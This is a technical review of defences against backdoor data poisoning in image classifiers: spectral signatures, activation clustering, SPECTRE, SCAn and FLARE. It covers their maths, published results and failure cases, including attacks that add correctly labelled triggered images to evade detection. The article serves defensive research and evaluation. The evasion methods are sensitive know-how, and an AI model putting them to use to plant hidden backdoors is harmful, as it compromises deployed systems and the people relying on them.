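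If a class has natural subgroups, two-means might separate those instead of the poisoned and clean images. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and accuracy was still 99.9%. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets", and their algorithm removed every poisoned car from it. In both experiments, the network had trained on the merged class, so it didn't need to keep the subgroups apart. Results may differ if the subgroups remain distinct in the features, as in the earlier example of indoor and outdoor dogs.

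Weak triggers are harder to detect. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean features do not separate well when the trigger is as subtle as one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

### How clean variance hides the poison

Both methods can miss a group that is easy to separate along the right direction. Suppose a class has two uncorrelated features, with clean variances of 100 and 1. Poisoned images make up 5% of the class and have the same variances, but their mean is 6 units, or six standard deviations, higher on the second feature. A defender who looked at the second feature alone would find nearly all of them.

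| Scale of the features | Variance of the first | Variance of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Original, clean images only | 100 | 1 |
| Original, with poison | 100 | 2.71 |
| Divided by the clean standard deviations, with poison | 1 | 2.71 |
| Divided by the standard deviations of the mixed class | 1 | 1 |

The poison adds $0.0475\times36=1.71$ to the variance of the second feature, which is far too little to make that feature the top direction. The spectral signature algorithm therefore scores images by the first feature, where clean and poisoned images look the same. It removes 7.5% of the class and on average only 7.5% of the poison. The shift would have to be about 46 instead of 6 for the second feature to have more variance than the first, or 100 if only 1% of the class were poisoned.

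Two-means has the same weakness. Its objective is to make the clusters as compact as possible, which is the same as maximising $p(1-p)\|d\|^2$, the last term of the mixture formula, where $p$ is the share of images in one cluster and $d$ is the difference between the cluster means. Separating the poison from the clean images gives a value of 1.71. If the first feature is Gaussian, cutting the class in half along it gives 64, so two-means makes that cut and puts half of the poison in each cluster. Under the relative-size test, the even split would then be a sign that the class is clean.

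Independent component analysis usually begins by giving every direction equal variance, which may be why Chen and colleagues found that it worked better than principal components. With variances equalized in the example, separating the poison at 5% would account for 63% of the variance of the second feature, almost the same as the 64% from splitting a Gaussian feature in half. At 10% poison, separating the poison would account for 76%, making it the better split.

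### Estimating the clean covariance with SPECTRE

The third row of the table suggests a better approach. If the defender could whiten the features with the clean covariance, the poison would stand out in the top direction. Whitening with the covariance of the mixed class (last row) removes the signal completely, because the defender then divides by variance that includes the poison's contribution.

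SPECTRE (Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation) estimates the mean and covariance of the clean features from the mixed class. It uses a robust estimator, which a small share of bad data can shift only slightly. The estimator assumes that the clean features are Gaussian and checks for signs that some of the data are not.

In the example, the second feature has variance 1 after scaling by its mixed standard deviation, as a clean feature would. But the squares of a Gaussian feature with variance 1 have a variance of 2. Here they have a variance of 8, because the poisoned images have squares of around 12. The estimator searches all combinations of squares and products of features for one with a higher variance than Gaussian features would give. It discards the images with the most extreme values, computes the covariance again and repeats the search until it finds no such combination.

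For Gaussian clean data, the error of this estimate provably does not grow with the number of features. But the proof requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ images, where $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of images that are poisoned. With 4,096 features and 5% poison, that is about 6.7 billion images, ignoring constant factors, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000.

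SPECTRE therefore first projects the features onto the class's top $k$ singular vectors. Even with $k=20$, the guarantee requires 160,000 images by the same rough formula, so it doesn't cover SPECTRE as used in practice. If $k$ is too small, the projection may lose the direction of the poison. If $k$ is too large, the projection includes directions in which the clean features have heavy tails, which the estimator can mistake for poison. $k$ had to be at most 55 for one attack and at least 85 for another.

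After whitening, SPECTRE gives each image a score that combines two simpler ones. For a whitened feature vector $\tilde h$ and the covariance $\tilde\Sigma$ of all the whitened vectors in the class, the score is

$$\tau=\frac{\tilde h^\top Q\,\tilde h}{\mathrm{tr}\,Q},\qquad Q=\exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|-1}\right)$$

where $\|\tilde\Sigma\|$ is the largest variance in any direction. With $\alpha=0$, the score is the squared length of the vector divided by $k$, which treats every direction equally. As $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the squared position along the top direction alone. SPECTRE uses $\alpha=4$, which in the two-feature example gives the second feature $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight of the first.

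The compromise helps because even one trigger can shift features in several directions. In a one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, removing the images with the highest scores left 118 poisoned images when the score used only the top direction, 3 when it used the squared length, and none when it used the compromise with $\alpha=4$.

To choose $k$, SPECTRE runs with many values, removes the suspected images each time, and whitens the whole class with the covariance of the remaining images. It keeps the $k$ that gives the highest average score, because removing the right images should make the poison stand out most. Over a range of attacks, this removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. With $k$ fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% on average and none in the worst case.

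SPECTRE takes the class with the highest average score as the target. This was correct in every attack where the trigger worked on more than a third of test images. The defender still has to estimate the number of poisoned images, because SPECTRE also removes 1.5 times that estimate.

### How well SPECTRE works

The original tests of SPECTRE compared it with spectral signatures and clustering on CIFAR-10, where the target class, deer, had 5,000 clean images. In most attacks, the poisoned images were trucks labelled "deer". In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image carried only one of the three pixels, which splits the signature over several directions. The attacker then used all three pixels at test time. In the clean-label attacks, the attacker made pictures of deer harder to recognise and added a patch to the corners, so that the network would rely on the patch.

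| Attack | Poisoned images | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Faint wave pattern | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Clean label, small pixel changes | 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| Clean label, blended by a generative model | 250 | 47 | 78 | 250 |

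After the model was retrained without the images that SPECTRE removed, the pixel and wave triggers in the table worked on at most 0.4% of test images. Clustering removed 375 of the 500 poisoned images in the first row, but the remaining 125 were enough to plant a backdoor that worked 82% of the time.

Spectral signatures did much worse here than in the 18 attacks that Tran and colleagues tested. Those attacks used other pairs of classes, and some used the larger X and L shapes as triggers, so both sets of results may be right for the attacks they cover. The clustering method in the table also differs from the original. It had the advantage of information on which cluster contained more poison, but it used principal components, which Chen and colleagues had found less effective.

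SPECTRE's results also depend on the pair of classes. Tests on nine other pairs gave similar results for the one-pixel attack, but not for the three-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, where SPECTRE removed no poisoned images for two pairs and only one for another pair, dogs labelled as cats. For that pair, the trigger worked on 53% of test images without a defence and on 67% after SPECTRE. SPECTRE may have failed because the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images in an earlier layer, so whitening the later features couldn't separate them.

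In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) apply SPECTRE to federated learning, in which many participants train one model together without sharing their images. They prove that their defence, which uses SPECTRE as its filter, prevents a backdoor in a simplified setting, and they call this the first theoretical justification for defences based on robust covariance.

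In their experiments, the small amount of poison that the filter missed in each round added up over long training. With 3% of the participants malicious, the trigger's success rate on a set of handwritten characters approached 100% over 12,000 rounds under every existing defence they tried, though it rose most slowly with SPECTRE. Their solution is to train a second model from scratch on the filtered data and stop early, before it can learn the backdoor. When the main model predicts the target class, the second model makes the final decision. On the handwritten characters, this reduced the trigger's success rate by 95–99%.

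## Can a discriminant find poisoned images without knowing which they are?

Fisher's discriminant requires the means of the clean and poisoned groups and the covariance they share. A defender with a suspect training set can't compute the means directly, because nobody has labelled the groups. But if clean images vary the same way in every class, the defender can estimate the covariance from a small set of trusted images. The defender can then look for the two groups in each class that best fit that covariance. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector based on this idea, called the statistical contamination analyser (SCAn).

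### Triggers that work on only some classes

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for source-specific backdoors, in which the trigger works only on images of certain classes. For example, a trigger could make a face-recognition system mistake one dishonest administrator for the chief executive, but have no effect when anyone else wears it.

An ordinary trigger largely overrides the rest of the picture. In one test, Tang and colleagues took 200 pictures from a single class of traffic signs, added a trigger and the target label, and put them in the training set. The trigger worked on 54.6% of pictures from all classes, and on 98.7% of random pictures that belonged to no class. In a network with a source-specific backdoor, the trigger worked on 97% of pictures from the source class but only 12% of the others.

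A network learning a source-specific backdoor has to combine the trigger with what the picture shows, so the trigger has less influence on the features. When Tang and colleagues plotted the target class on its first two principal components, the poisoned images from an ordinary backdoor formed a separate cluster, but those from a source-specific backdoor were mixed in with the clean images.

The mixture formula from the previous section suggests why. A weaker trigger leaves the clean and poisoned means closer together, so the poison adds less variance along the line between them. The two directions with the most variance may then both be nearly perpendicular to that line, so the groups can overlap in the plot but still be separate in another direction.

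### Identity and variation

SCAn relies on two assumptions. One is that a feature vector $z$ is the sum of a class identity and an independent variation:

$$z=\mu_c+e$$

In face recognition, the identity $\mu_c$ represents the person, and the variation $e$ represents pose, expression and lighting. The other assumption is that $e$ has the same distribution in every clean class and among the clean images of the infected class. A smile, for example, should change everyone's feature vectors in much the same way.

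If $e$ is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, every clean class is Gaussian with its own mean and the same covariance. The linear discriminant and the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues are both based on this model. SCAn also assumes that the identities come from a Gaussian with covariance $S_\mu$. An infected class has two identities, one for its clean images and one for its poisoned images, and SCAn assumes that both groups have covariance $\Sigma$.

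### Estimating the covariances

SCAn estimates $S_\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from trusted images by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden quantities and updating the parameters. For a class with $m$ trusted images and average feature vector $\bar z$, the formulas in the paper's appendix simplify to

$$\hat\mu=S_\mu\left(S_\mu+\tfrac1m\Sigma\right)^{-1}\bar z,\qquad \hat e_i=z_i-\hat\mu$$

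where the features have an overall mean of zero. The new $S_\mu$ is the covariance of the estimated identities, and the new $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the estimated variations. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

The identity estimate is the class average pulled towards the overall mean, more strongly when the class has few images. With a single feature and $S_\mu=\Sigma=4$, the estimate is half the class average when the class has one image and 96% of it when the class has 25. With hundreds of images per class, $\Sigma$ is almost the same as the pooled covariance that Lee and colleagues use.

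### Fitting one group, then two

For each class in the suspect training set, SCAn first fits a single group with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It then fits two groups as follows:

1. Assign each image to one of two groups at random.
2. Estimate the group means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ with the formula above.
3. Compute Fisher's direction, $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$.
4. Put an image in group 1 if $w^\top z$ is greater than $\tfrac12(\mu_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_1-\mu_2^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_2)$, and in group 2 otherwise.
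5. Go back to step 2 until the groups stop changing.

The threshold in step 4 is the score of the point halfway between the means. The paper prints the inequality reversed, which would assign each image to the farther group. The procedure is essentially two-means clustering with Mahalanobis distance. SPECTRE also measures features relative to the clean covariance, but it must estimate that covariance from the suspect class.

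SCAn compares the two fits by a likelihood ratio. Twice its logarithm is

$$J=\sum_i\left[(z_i-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z_i-\mu)-(z_i-\mu_{g_i})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z_i-\mu_{g_i})\right]$$

where $g_i$ is the group of image $i$. The sum measures how much closer the images are to their group means than to the class mean. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, show that it reduces to

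$$J=\frac{n_1n_2}{N}\Delta^2$$

for groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ images, $N$ in total, whose means are a Mahalanobis distance $\Delta$ apart. This is the variance that the poison adds in the mixture formula, measured in whitened features and multiplied by the number of images.

### An example with six images

Suppose that in the trusted images the first feature has variance 100, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A class contains four clean images at (−12,−1), (−4,1), (4,−1) and (12,1), and two poisoned ones at (−8,6) and (8,6). The following table compares two ways of dividing these six images into two groups. The middle column uses the same formula with ordinary distance, which gives the quantity that ordinary two-means tries to maximise.

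| Split | With ordinary distance | $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| Left half and right half | 384 | 3.84 |
| Clean and poisoned | 48 | 48 |

As in the previous section, ordinary two-means favors cutting the class in half along the noisy first feature, while SCAn strongly favors the correct split.

The algorithm doesn't always find the correct groups. If the random start puts the clean image at (12,1) with the two poisoned ones, step 4 moves it back and the groups are correct after one round. But if the random start splits the images into left and right halves, no image moves and the algorithm stops with $J=3.84$. A defender should therefore try several starts and keep the result with the highest $J$.

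### Comparing the classes

Splitting a class into two groups always fits it at least as well as treating it as one, so $J$ is large even for a clean class. Cutting a Gaussian class in half gives a $J$ of about 0.64 per image, or 3,200 for a class of 5,000.

Tang and colleagues invoke Wilks' theorem, by which such a statistic, under certain conditions, follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of extra parameters. With 512 features, that distribution has mean 512 and standard deviation 32, so a clean class with $J=3{,}200$ would look heavily infected. The theorem doesn't apply when the algorithm also assigns the images to groups.

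SCAn avoids this problem by comparing the classes with one another. It computes $\bar J_c=(J_c-k)/\sqrt{2k}$ for each class $c$, and then

$$J_c^*=\frac{|\bar J_c-\mathrm{median}(\bar J)|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}(\bar J)}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the classes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation for Gaussian data. SCAn reports a class as infected if $J_c^*$ is above $e^2$, or about 7.4. The value of $k$ cancels, so the failure of Wilks' theorem does no harm here. Class size does matter, because $J$ grows with $N$. In a data set with unequal classes, a defender might do better to compare $J/N$.

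The comparison only works if most classes are clean, because the median comes from an infected class when more than half are infected. When trusted images made up 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss infected classes once an attacker used eight triggers with eight different targets. With 18%, it still worked with 21 of 43 traffic-sign classes infected. An attack that infects more than half of the classes is easier to notice in other ways, because on ImageNet it lowered the network's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%.

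### Results on traffic signs and other images

Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 backdoored networks on traffic signs and 320 on CIFAR-10 for each type of backdoor, and gave SCAn 1,000 clean test images. They compared it with activation clustering and with Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small pattern that sends every image to the same class. The table gives the share of clean classes that each method wrongly flagged when its threshold caught 95% of infected classes:

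| Method | Traffic signs, ordinary backdoor | Traffic signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |

With 42 clean classes per network, a rate of 0.15% means about one false alarm for every 16 networks. When SCAn was set to catch 99.5% of infected classes, the false-alarm rate on traffic signs rose only to 0.19%. However, the attacks used a lot of poison: on CIFAR-10, the target class contained 1,000 source-specific poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones.

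SCAn also found the target class on ImageNet and on MegaFace, a face data set with 647,608 classes. These tests used 10% of each data set as trusted images, but in a later test 0.3% was enough, which is about 118 images for traffic signs. The network has 512 features, so a covariance estimated from 118 images has no inverse, and SCAn would need shrinkage or a similar correction that its published formulas don't include. SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned.

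SCAn can also check images one at a time as they reach a finished classifier. It adds each new image to its class, refits the two groups, and flags the image if the class looks infected and the image falls in the group with fewer trusted images. At a 95% detection rate, it wrongly flagged 0.32% of clean traffic signs under a source-specific attack. But it becomes reliable only after about 50 attacked images, so the first few dozen could get through.

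An attacker might try to predict $\Sigma$ and choose a trigger to suit it. Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same data from different random starts and found that their estimates of $\Sigma$ differed by about as much as the size of $\Sigma$ itself. This gives less protection than the size of the difference suggests, because two networks can compute the same features in a different order, which can make their covariance matrices very different while leaving every Mahalanobis distance the same. Tang and colleagues also searched directly for a trigger that would lower $J^*$. They made no progress after 10,000 rounds and a month of computing, though a better search might succeed.

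### When classes vary differently

Tang and colleagues believe that classes share the same variation in tasks such as face and traffic-sign recognition, but they didn't measure each class's covariance. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes SCAn as specific to tasks where this assumption holds. The assumption is less plausible for general photographs, since dogs can change posture and trucks can't. Kamoi and Kobayashi also observed elongated class clusters that don't fit a single covariance.

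Suppose all classes are the same size. $J$ per image is about 0.64 for an ordinary clean class and about 1.71 for a class in which 5% of the images are poisoned and lie 6 standard deviations from the clean ones, so the poisoned class should stand out.

A clean class with natural subgroups can stand out even more. If half of the dog pictures are indoors and half outdoors, and the two halves are 4 standard deviations apart, $J$ per image is $0.25\times16=4$. SCAn would score this class higher than the poisoned one. Tang and colleagues saw a milder effect on MegaFace, where clean classes with both baby and adult pictures of the same person had a higher $J^*$ than other clean classes, though still well below the infected ones.

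SCAn can also miss poison in a class that varies less than the others. If the clean images of the infected class have half the usual standard deviation, poison that is 6 of the class's own standard deviations away is only 3 of the shared standard deviations away. $J$ per image is then about 0.43, less than for an ordinary clean class, so the class would not look infected even though the poison would be easy to separate within it.

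Even if the infected class fits the model, differences among the clean classes can raise the threshold enough that SCAn misses it. If the median distance of the classes from 0.64 is 0.01, the infected class at 1.71 has a $J^*$ of about 72. If the median distance is 0.2, its $J^*$ is 3.6, and SCAn doesn't report it.

A large amount of poison makes up for some of these errors. With 1,000 poisoned images in a class of 6,000, a distance of just 3 standard deviations gives a $J$ of 1.25 per image. This may be why SCAn did so well on CIFAR-10 despite the differences between its classes.

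### Later evaluations

Ma, Wang and colleagues tested SCAn on backdoors in which each image has its own trigger. With ordinary triggers on traffic signs, it found 95.9% of infected classes, and 96.5% of the classes it reported were infected. With individual triggers, these figures fell to 44.2% and 31.7%. $J$ depends only on the difference between averages, and if different triggers shift the features in different directions, the shifts partly cancel in the average. The attacker in these tests trained the trigger generator together with the classifier, and so had more control than an attacker who can only poison the data.

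Ma and colleagues also found that about 60% of individual features failed a test for a Gaussian distribution. That alone doesn't show that SCAn will fail, because its fitting procedure can still separate non-Gaussian groups whose means are far apart. A more informative experiment used the team's own detector, Beatrix, which computes products of features and compares the two groups with a test that makes no assumption about their distribution. Replacing this test with a Mahalanobis distance lowered the F1 score for finding infected classes from 91% to 75% on traffic signs and from 91% to 15% on CIFAR-10.

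SCAn can find an infected class and still miss many of the poisoned images in it. *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested SCAn on source-specific backdoors, where it identified 96.0% of infected classes in a 20-class subset of ImageNet and 96.7% on traffic signs. It wrongly flagged about 5% of clean classes, or one false alarm per network on the ImageNet subset and two on traffic signs. Within the infected classes, it caught 65.1% of the poisoned images on the ImageNet subset and wrongly flagged 34.5% of the clean ones. On traffic signs it did worse than chance, catching 33.4% of the poisoned images and flagging 52.2% of the clean ones.

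These results are hard to reconcile, because a split that mixes clean and poisoned images should give a low $J$. Class size may explain the discrepancy. The ImageNet classes had 800 clean images on average, and the attacker added 400 poisoned ones to the target class. Since $J$ grows with the number of images, the additions would raise it by about half even if the split didn't separate clean images from poisoned ones. The image-level results were almost the same for ordinary backdoors, so the source-specific trigger probably didn't cause them. SCAn was also slow, taking 11.2 hours on the ImageNet subset, while Wang and colleagues report 124 seconds for the main step of their own method.

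Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested SCAn with 30 clean images per class. On CIFAR-10 it identified the poisoned class in only five of twelve attacks, and in those five it removed 90–100% of the poison and almost no clean images. It succeeded in all four attacks that poisoned 5% of the training set but in only one of the eight that poisoned 1% or 2%, which is expected if $J$ depends on the amount of poison. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) reports results that also fit this explanation, with SCAn scoring perfectly on two benchmarks that contained hundreds of poisoned images.

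The number of trusted images may also have mattered. Thirty per class is only 300 on CIFAR-10, where Tang and colleagues used 1,000. If Yang and colleagues gave SCAn the 512 features of the network's last layer before the output, 300 images were too few for an invertible covariance matrix. Thirty per class gives 3,000 images on CIFAR-100 and 6,000 on Tiny ImageNet, and SCAn identified the poisoned class in six of nine attacks on each. But it missed the source-specific backdoor, the attack it was designed to detect, on all three data sets.

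For each image, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose finds the weighted average of clean images from the same class that is closest to it in feature space, and subtracts that average. It then looks for a direction that many of the remainders share, without borrowing a covariance from other classes. With the same 30 clean images per class, it removed at least 98% of the poison in every attack. It still compares classes to decide which one is infected, and without that comparison it wrongly flagged about half of all clean images.

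## When do poisoned images fail to separate from clean ones?

The detectors in the last two sections look for a second group of images inside a class. They can work only if the trained model's features for poisoned images differ noticeably from its features for clean ones. An attacker who chooses the images can try to prevent this, and some kinds of poison produce no obvious second group even when the attacker isn't trying to avoid detection.

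### The exact assumption

Take a network that has trained on the whole poisoned data set, and write $H^c$ for the feature vectors of all training images that carry the label $c$:

$$H^c=\{h(x_i):\ y_i=c\}$$

Latent separability means that $H^c$ splits into a clean and a poisoned cluster for the target class and forms a single cluster for every other class. The first condition lets a detector pick out the poisoned images within the target class, and the second lets it identify the target class. The earlier example of indoor and outdoor dogs breaks the second condition, but this section is mostly about the first.

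The definition gives no minimum distance between the clusters. Qi and colleagues measure how separate the clusters are with the silhouette score, which activation clustering also uses. They compute it with the true labels, so it measures the separation itself rather than a detector's ability to find it.

### Why the clusters usually form

One explanation is that the trigger dominates the features. As in the earlier example of marked planes, the network has to learn a very strong signal for the trigger, which only poisoned images have.

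The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut for the poisoned images, outputting "bird" whenever the trigger is present and ignoring the rest of the picture. Recognising birds and recognising the trigger are then nearly unrelated tasks, so training need not produce similar features for clean bird images and poisoned ones.

Qi and colleagues present these as complementary intuitions and prove neither, but they lead to different predictions. If the trigger adds a strong signal to otherwise normal features, a poisoned plane should still resemble other planes in some directions in feature space. If the network ignores the rest of the picture, the poisoned plane need not resemble them. The digits that Chen and colleagues studied fit the first explanation better, because the poisoned images lay near clean images of the digits they actually showed.

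### Attacks that weaken the separation

Both explanations suggest the same countermeasure for attackers. In an ordinary backdoor attack, every image with the trigger has the target label. Qi and colleagues also add images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. A network that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify these images. A simple rule for telling the two groups apart fails too, because the attacker chooses at random which images keep their labels. To fit them all, the network has to combine the trigger with other details of each image.

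The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses weaker or partial triggers in the training images and the full trigger at test time. Different training images carry different parts of the trigger, so their features shift in different directions.

Clean variance can hide poison more easily when the poisoned images are few or split among several triggers. Suppose poisoned images make up 3% of a class and lie 3 standard deviations from the clean ones along a feature with variance 1. By the mixture formula, they add only $0.03\times0.97\times9=0.26$ to that variance, although a defender who knew the feature could use it to rank a poisoned image above a clean one 98% of the time. If four triggers each shifted a quarter of the poison by the same distance in perpendicular directions, each would add only 0.07 to the variance along its own direction.

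### Results with 150 poisoned images

Qi and colleagues tested six standard attacks and two of their own on CIFAR-10. Each attack put 150 mislabelled or otherwise harmful images into the target class, making up about 3% of that class. One of the new attacks blends a faint picture into the whole image, and the other uses small patches. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each detector removed, and how often the trigger worked before and after SPECTRE cleaned the data.

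| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Trigger works, no defence | Trigger works, after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended picture | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 89.0% | 5.7% |
| Patch | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Invisible trigger, different for each image | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 95.3% | 1.0% |
| Visible trigger, different for each image | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 7.7% |
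| Clean label | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 93.6% | 1.6% |
| Source-specific | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| New attack, blended | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 76.5% | 69.0% |
| New attack, patches | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.5% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in all six standard attacks and almost none in the two new ones. After the defender cleaned the data with SPECTRE or any of the other detectors and retrained the model, the blended trigger still worked at least 62% of the time and the patches at least 93%.

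The figures for activation clustering and SCAn are weaker evidence, because both methods completely missed the ordinary blended attack. Each figure is an average over three runs, and values near 33% and 67% suggest that a detector found nearly all the poison in one or two runs and none in the rest. These two methods seem unreliable with only 150 poisoned images, even when the attacker does nothing to evade them.

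Qi and colleagues favoured the defender in their tests by training networks both with and without random flips and crops, which can change detection a lot, and reporting the better result for each detector. They also checked that their choice of patches did not explain the result. When they used the same patches but no correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison and SCAn removed 92.0%.

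Including correctly labelled images is not enough to stop poisoned images from separating. The source-specific attack also uses some, but SPECTRE still removed all of its poison. The difference may be that a source-specific backdoor follows a simple rule based on the picture's class. No such rule fits the data in the new attacks.

The varied triggers are also necessary. When Qi and colleagues left them out of the blended attack, the trigger worked only 52.1% of the time before any defence and 32.5% after SPECTRE. When they kept the varied triggers but left out the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison, and the trigger then worked only 9.1% of the time.

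### The difference that the detectors missed

The poisoned images in the new attacks still differed from the clean ones, though much less than in ordinary attacks. Qi and colleagues found this difference with the boundary mentioned in the first section, which they fitted using the true labels.

Measuring the separation on the same images used to fit Fisher's direction overstates it. With the network's 64 features, if we picked 150 of 5,000 clean images at random and called them poisoned, the two groups would still differ along Fisher's direction by about 0.66 standard deviations on average.

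Other results suggest that a real difference remained. The silhouette score, which involves no fitting and would be near zero for two random groups, was 0.11 and 0.09 for the new attacks, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for the standard ones. Spectral signatures also did slightly better than chance. The method removed 225 images from each class, or about 4.4% of the target class, and caught 13.3% and 10.0% of the poison.

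SPECTRE caught none of the poisoned images in the patch attack. Overlap between poisoned and clean images is a harder explanation to support here, because removing 225 images from the target class at random would catch six or seven poisoned ones. SPECTRE removes images only from the class it identifies as the target, so it probably identified the wrong class. If so, its ranking of images within the target class might have been better than the result suggests.

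Attackers who control the training, and not just some of the data, can train the network to give clean and poisoned images the same features. It is an open question whether an attacker who can only choose images could make the features overlap completely.

### How much poison the attack can use

The new attacks work only within a limited range of numbers of mislabelled images. With 50, the blended trigger worked just 18.1% of the time, although the patches worked 75.1% of the time. When Qi and colleagues increased the number to 1,000, the attacks became much easier to detect. The network learns a strong signal from that many similar triggers, even though other images with triggers are correctly labelled. Larger numbers also make detection easier because, under the mixture formula, the same shift in features adds nearly five times as much variance with 1,000 poisoned images in the class as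 with 150.

Poisoning just a few images doesn't hide an ordinary attack. When a standard blended attack used 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 84% of them, and the trigger then worked only 8.7% of the time.

Results on other data and networks are less clear:

- **Traffic signs.** Spectral signatures removed 43.0% of the poison in the new blended attack and 74.4% in the new patch attack, but also 18% and 25% of all clean images. It removes the same number of images from every class, which can be most of a small class. SPECTRE removed nothing in either new attack, but it also removed nothing in three of the four ordinary ones.
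- **A ten-class subset of ImageNet.** SPECTRE removed all the poison in two ordinary attacks and none in the new ones. Activation clustering and SCAn removed none in any of the four.
- **Other networks on CIFAR-10.** With VGG-16, spectral signatures removed 59.3% and 53.3% of the poison in the new attacks, but with MobileNet-V2 it removed only about 3%. SPECTRE removed none with either.

The CIFAR-10 result shows that an attacker can defeat these detectors, but the best of them was often useless on traffic signs even without an attempt to defeat it.

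### Separation in other layers

These detectors all normally use one layer near the end of the network. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that the poison can be more visible in other layers. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison and plotted the features of 2,000 images at several depths. Some attacks had no single target class. In an all-to-all attack, each image with the trigger gets the label of the next class on the list, and in an untargeted attack it gets a random label.

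In an all-to-all attack with a patch, the poisoned images were separate from the clean ones at layers 6 and 10 but mixed with them in deeper layers. This is probably because early layers respond to the patch itself, while later layers must assign the poisoned images to ten different classes. With a trigger that warps the image slightly, the plots showed no clear separation at most layers, but they reduce many features to two dimensions, which can hide a difference.

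FLARE, their detector, combines all the hidden layers. It relies on batch normalisation, a common step in which each layer stores the average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of every feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces. The detector works as follows:

1. Use the stored $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ to convert each value in a feature map to a Gaussian density, and keep the lowest density in the map. This measures how unusual the map's most extreme value is.
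2. Collect these numbers from all layers, reduce them to a few dimensions, and cluster the whole training set at once, ignoring the labels.
3. If the clean images break up into separate clusters, leave out the last layer and try again, until most of the data hold together.
4. Split the data into two clusters and flag the one that stays intact over the wider range of densities.

The printed formula for step 1 omits the square in the Gaussian density. This is presumably a mistake, because without the square only unusually high values would count as extreme. Step 4 assumes that images that share a trigger cluster more tightly than clean photographs do.

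FLARE caught over 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 80.5% in the other, an untargeted attack with the warping trigger. It wrongly flagged at most 0.27% of clean images. Activation clustering caught at least 90% of the poisoned images in six of the eight attacks with a single target class, but under 1% in the other 14 attacks. FLARE caught 95.8% in the all-to-all warping attack, so the features contained a difference that the plots had not shown.

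Hou and colleagues also tested FLARE on the patch attack that Qi and colleagues designed to avoid separation. FLARE caught 92.1% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.05% of the clean ones. But Hou and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10%, or 5,000 images, which should make the attack much easier to detect than the original 150 mislabelled images. FLARE would also have left about 395 of the 5,000 in place, and Hou and colleagues do not report how often the trigger worked after retraining. The result therefore doesn't show that FLARE would stop the attack at 150 images.

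FLARE achieved almost perfect results against five ordinary attacks at poisoning rates down to 2%, but it depends on a setting that determines when the clean images count as a cohesive group. At the default of 0.02, it flagged almost no clean images, but at 0.05 it flagged 34% of them in one attack and 41% in another.

### Clean-label poisons

Clean-label poisoning weakens one of the reasons poisoned images separate from clean ones. If an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a deer and leaves the label "deer", the picture already contains evidence for its label. The trigger doesn't have to outweigh evidence for a different class, so the image's features can stay close to those of ordinary deer. Making the deer harder to recognise, as in the original tests of SPECTRE, can move the features away again, which may be why SPECTRE caught all the clean-label poison in the CIFAR-10 comparison.

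On this kind of attack, FLARE caught all the clean-label poison at a poisoning rate of 10%, while activation clustering caught none. But each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the training set, so at that rate the attacker has altered every picture in the target class, and FLARE only had to distinguish one altered class from nine clean ones. Accuracy after cleaning was 84.6%, compared with 94.2% for a network trained on clean data, a drop of about the size one would expect if a whole class were missing. The tests at 2% are more informative because most of the target class was clean, and FLARE still caught nearly all the poison.

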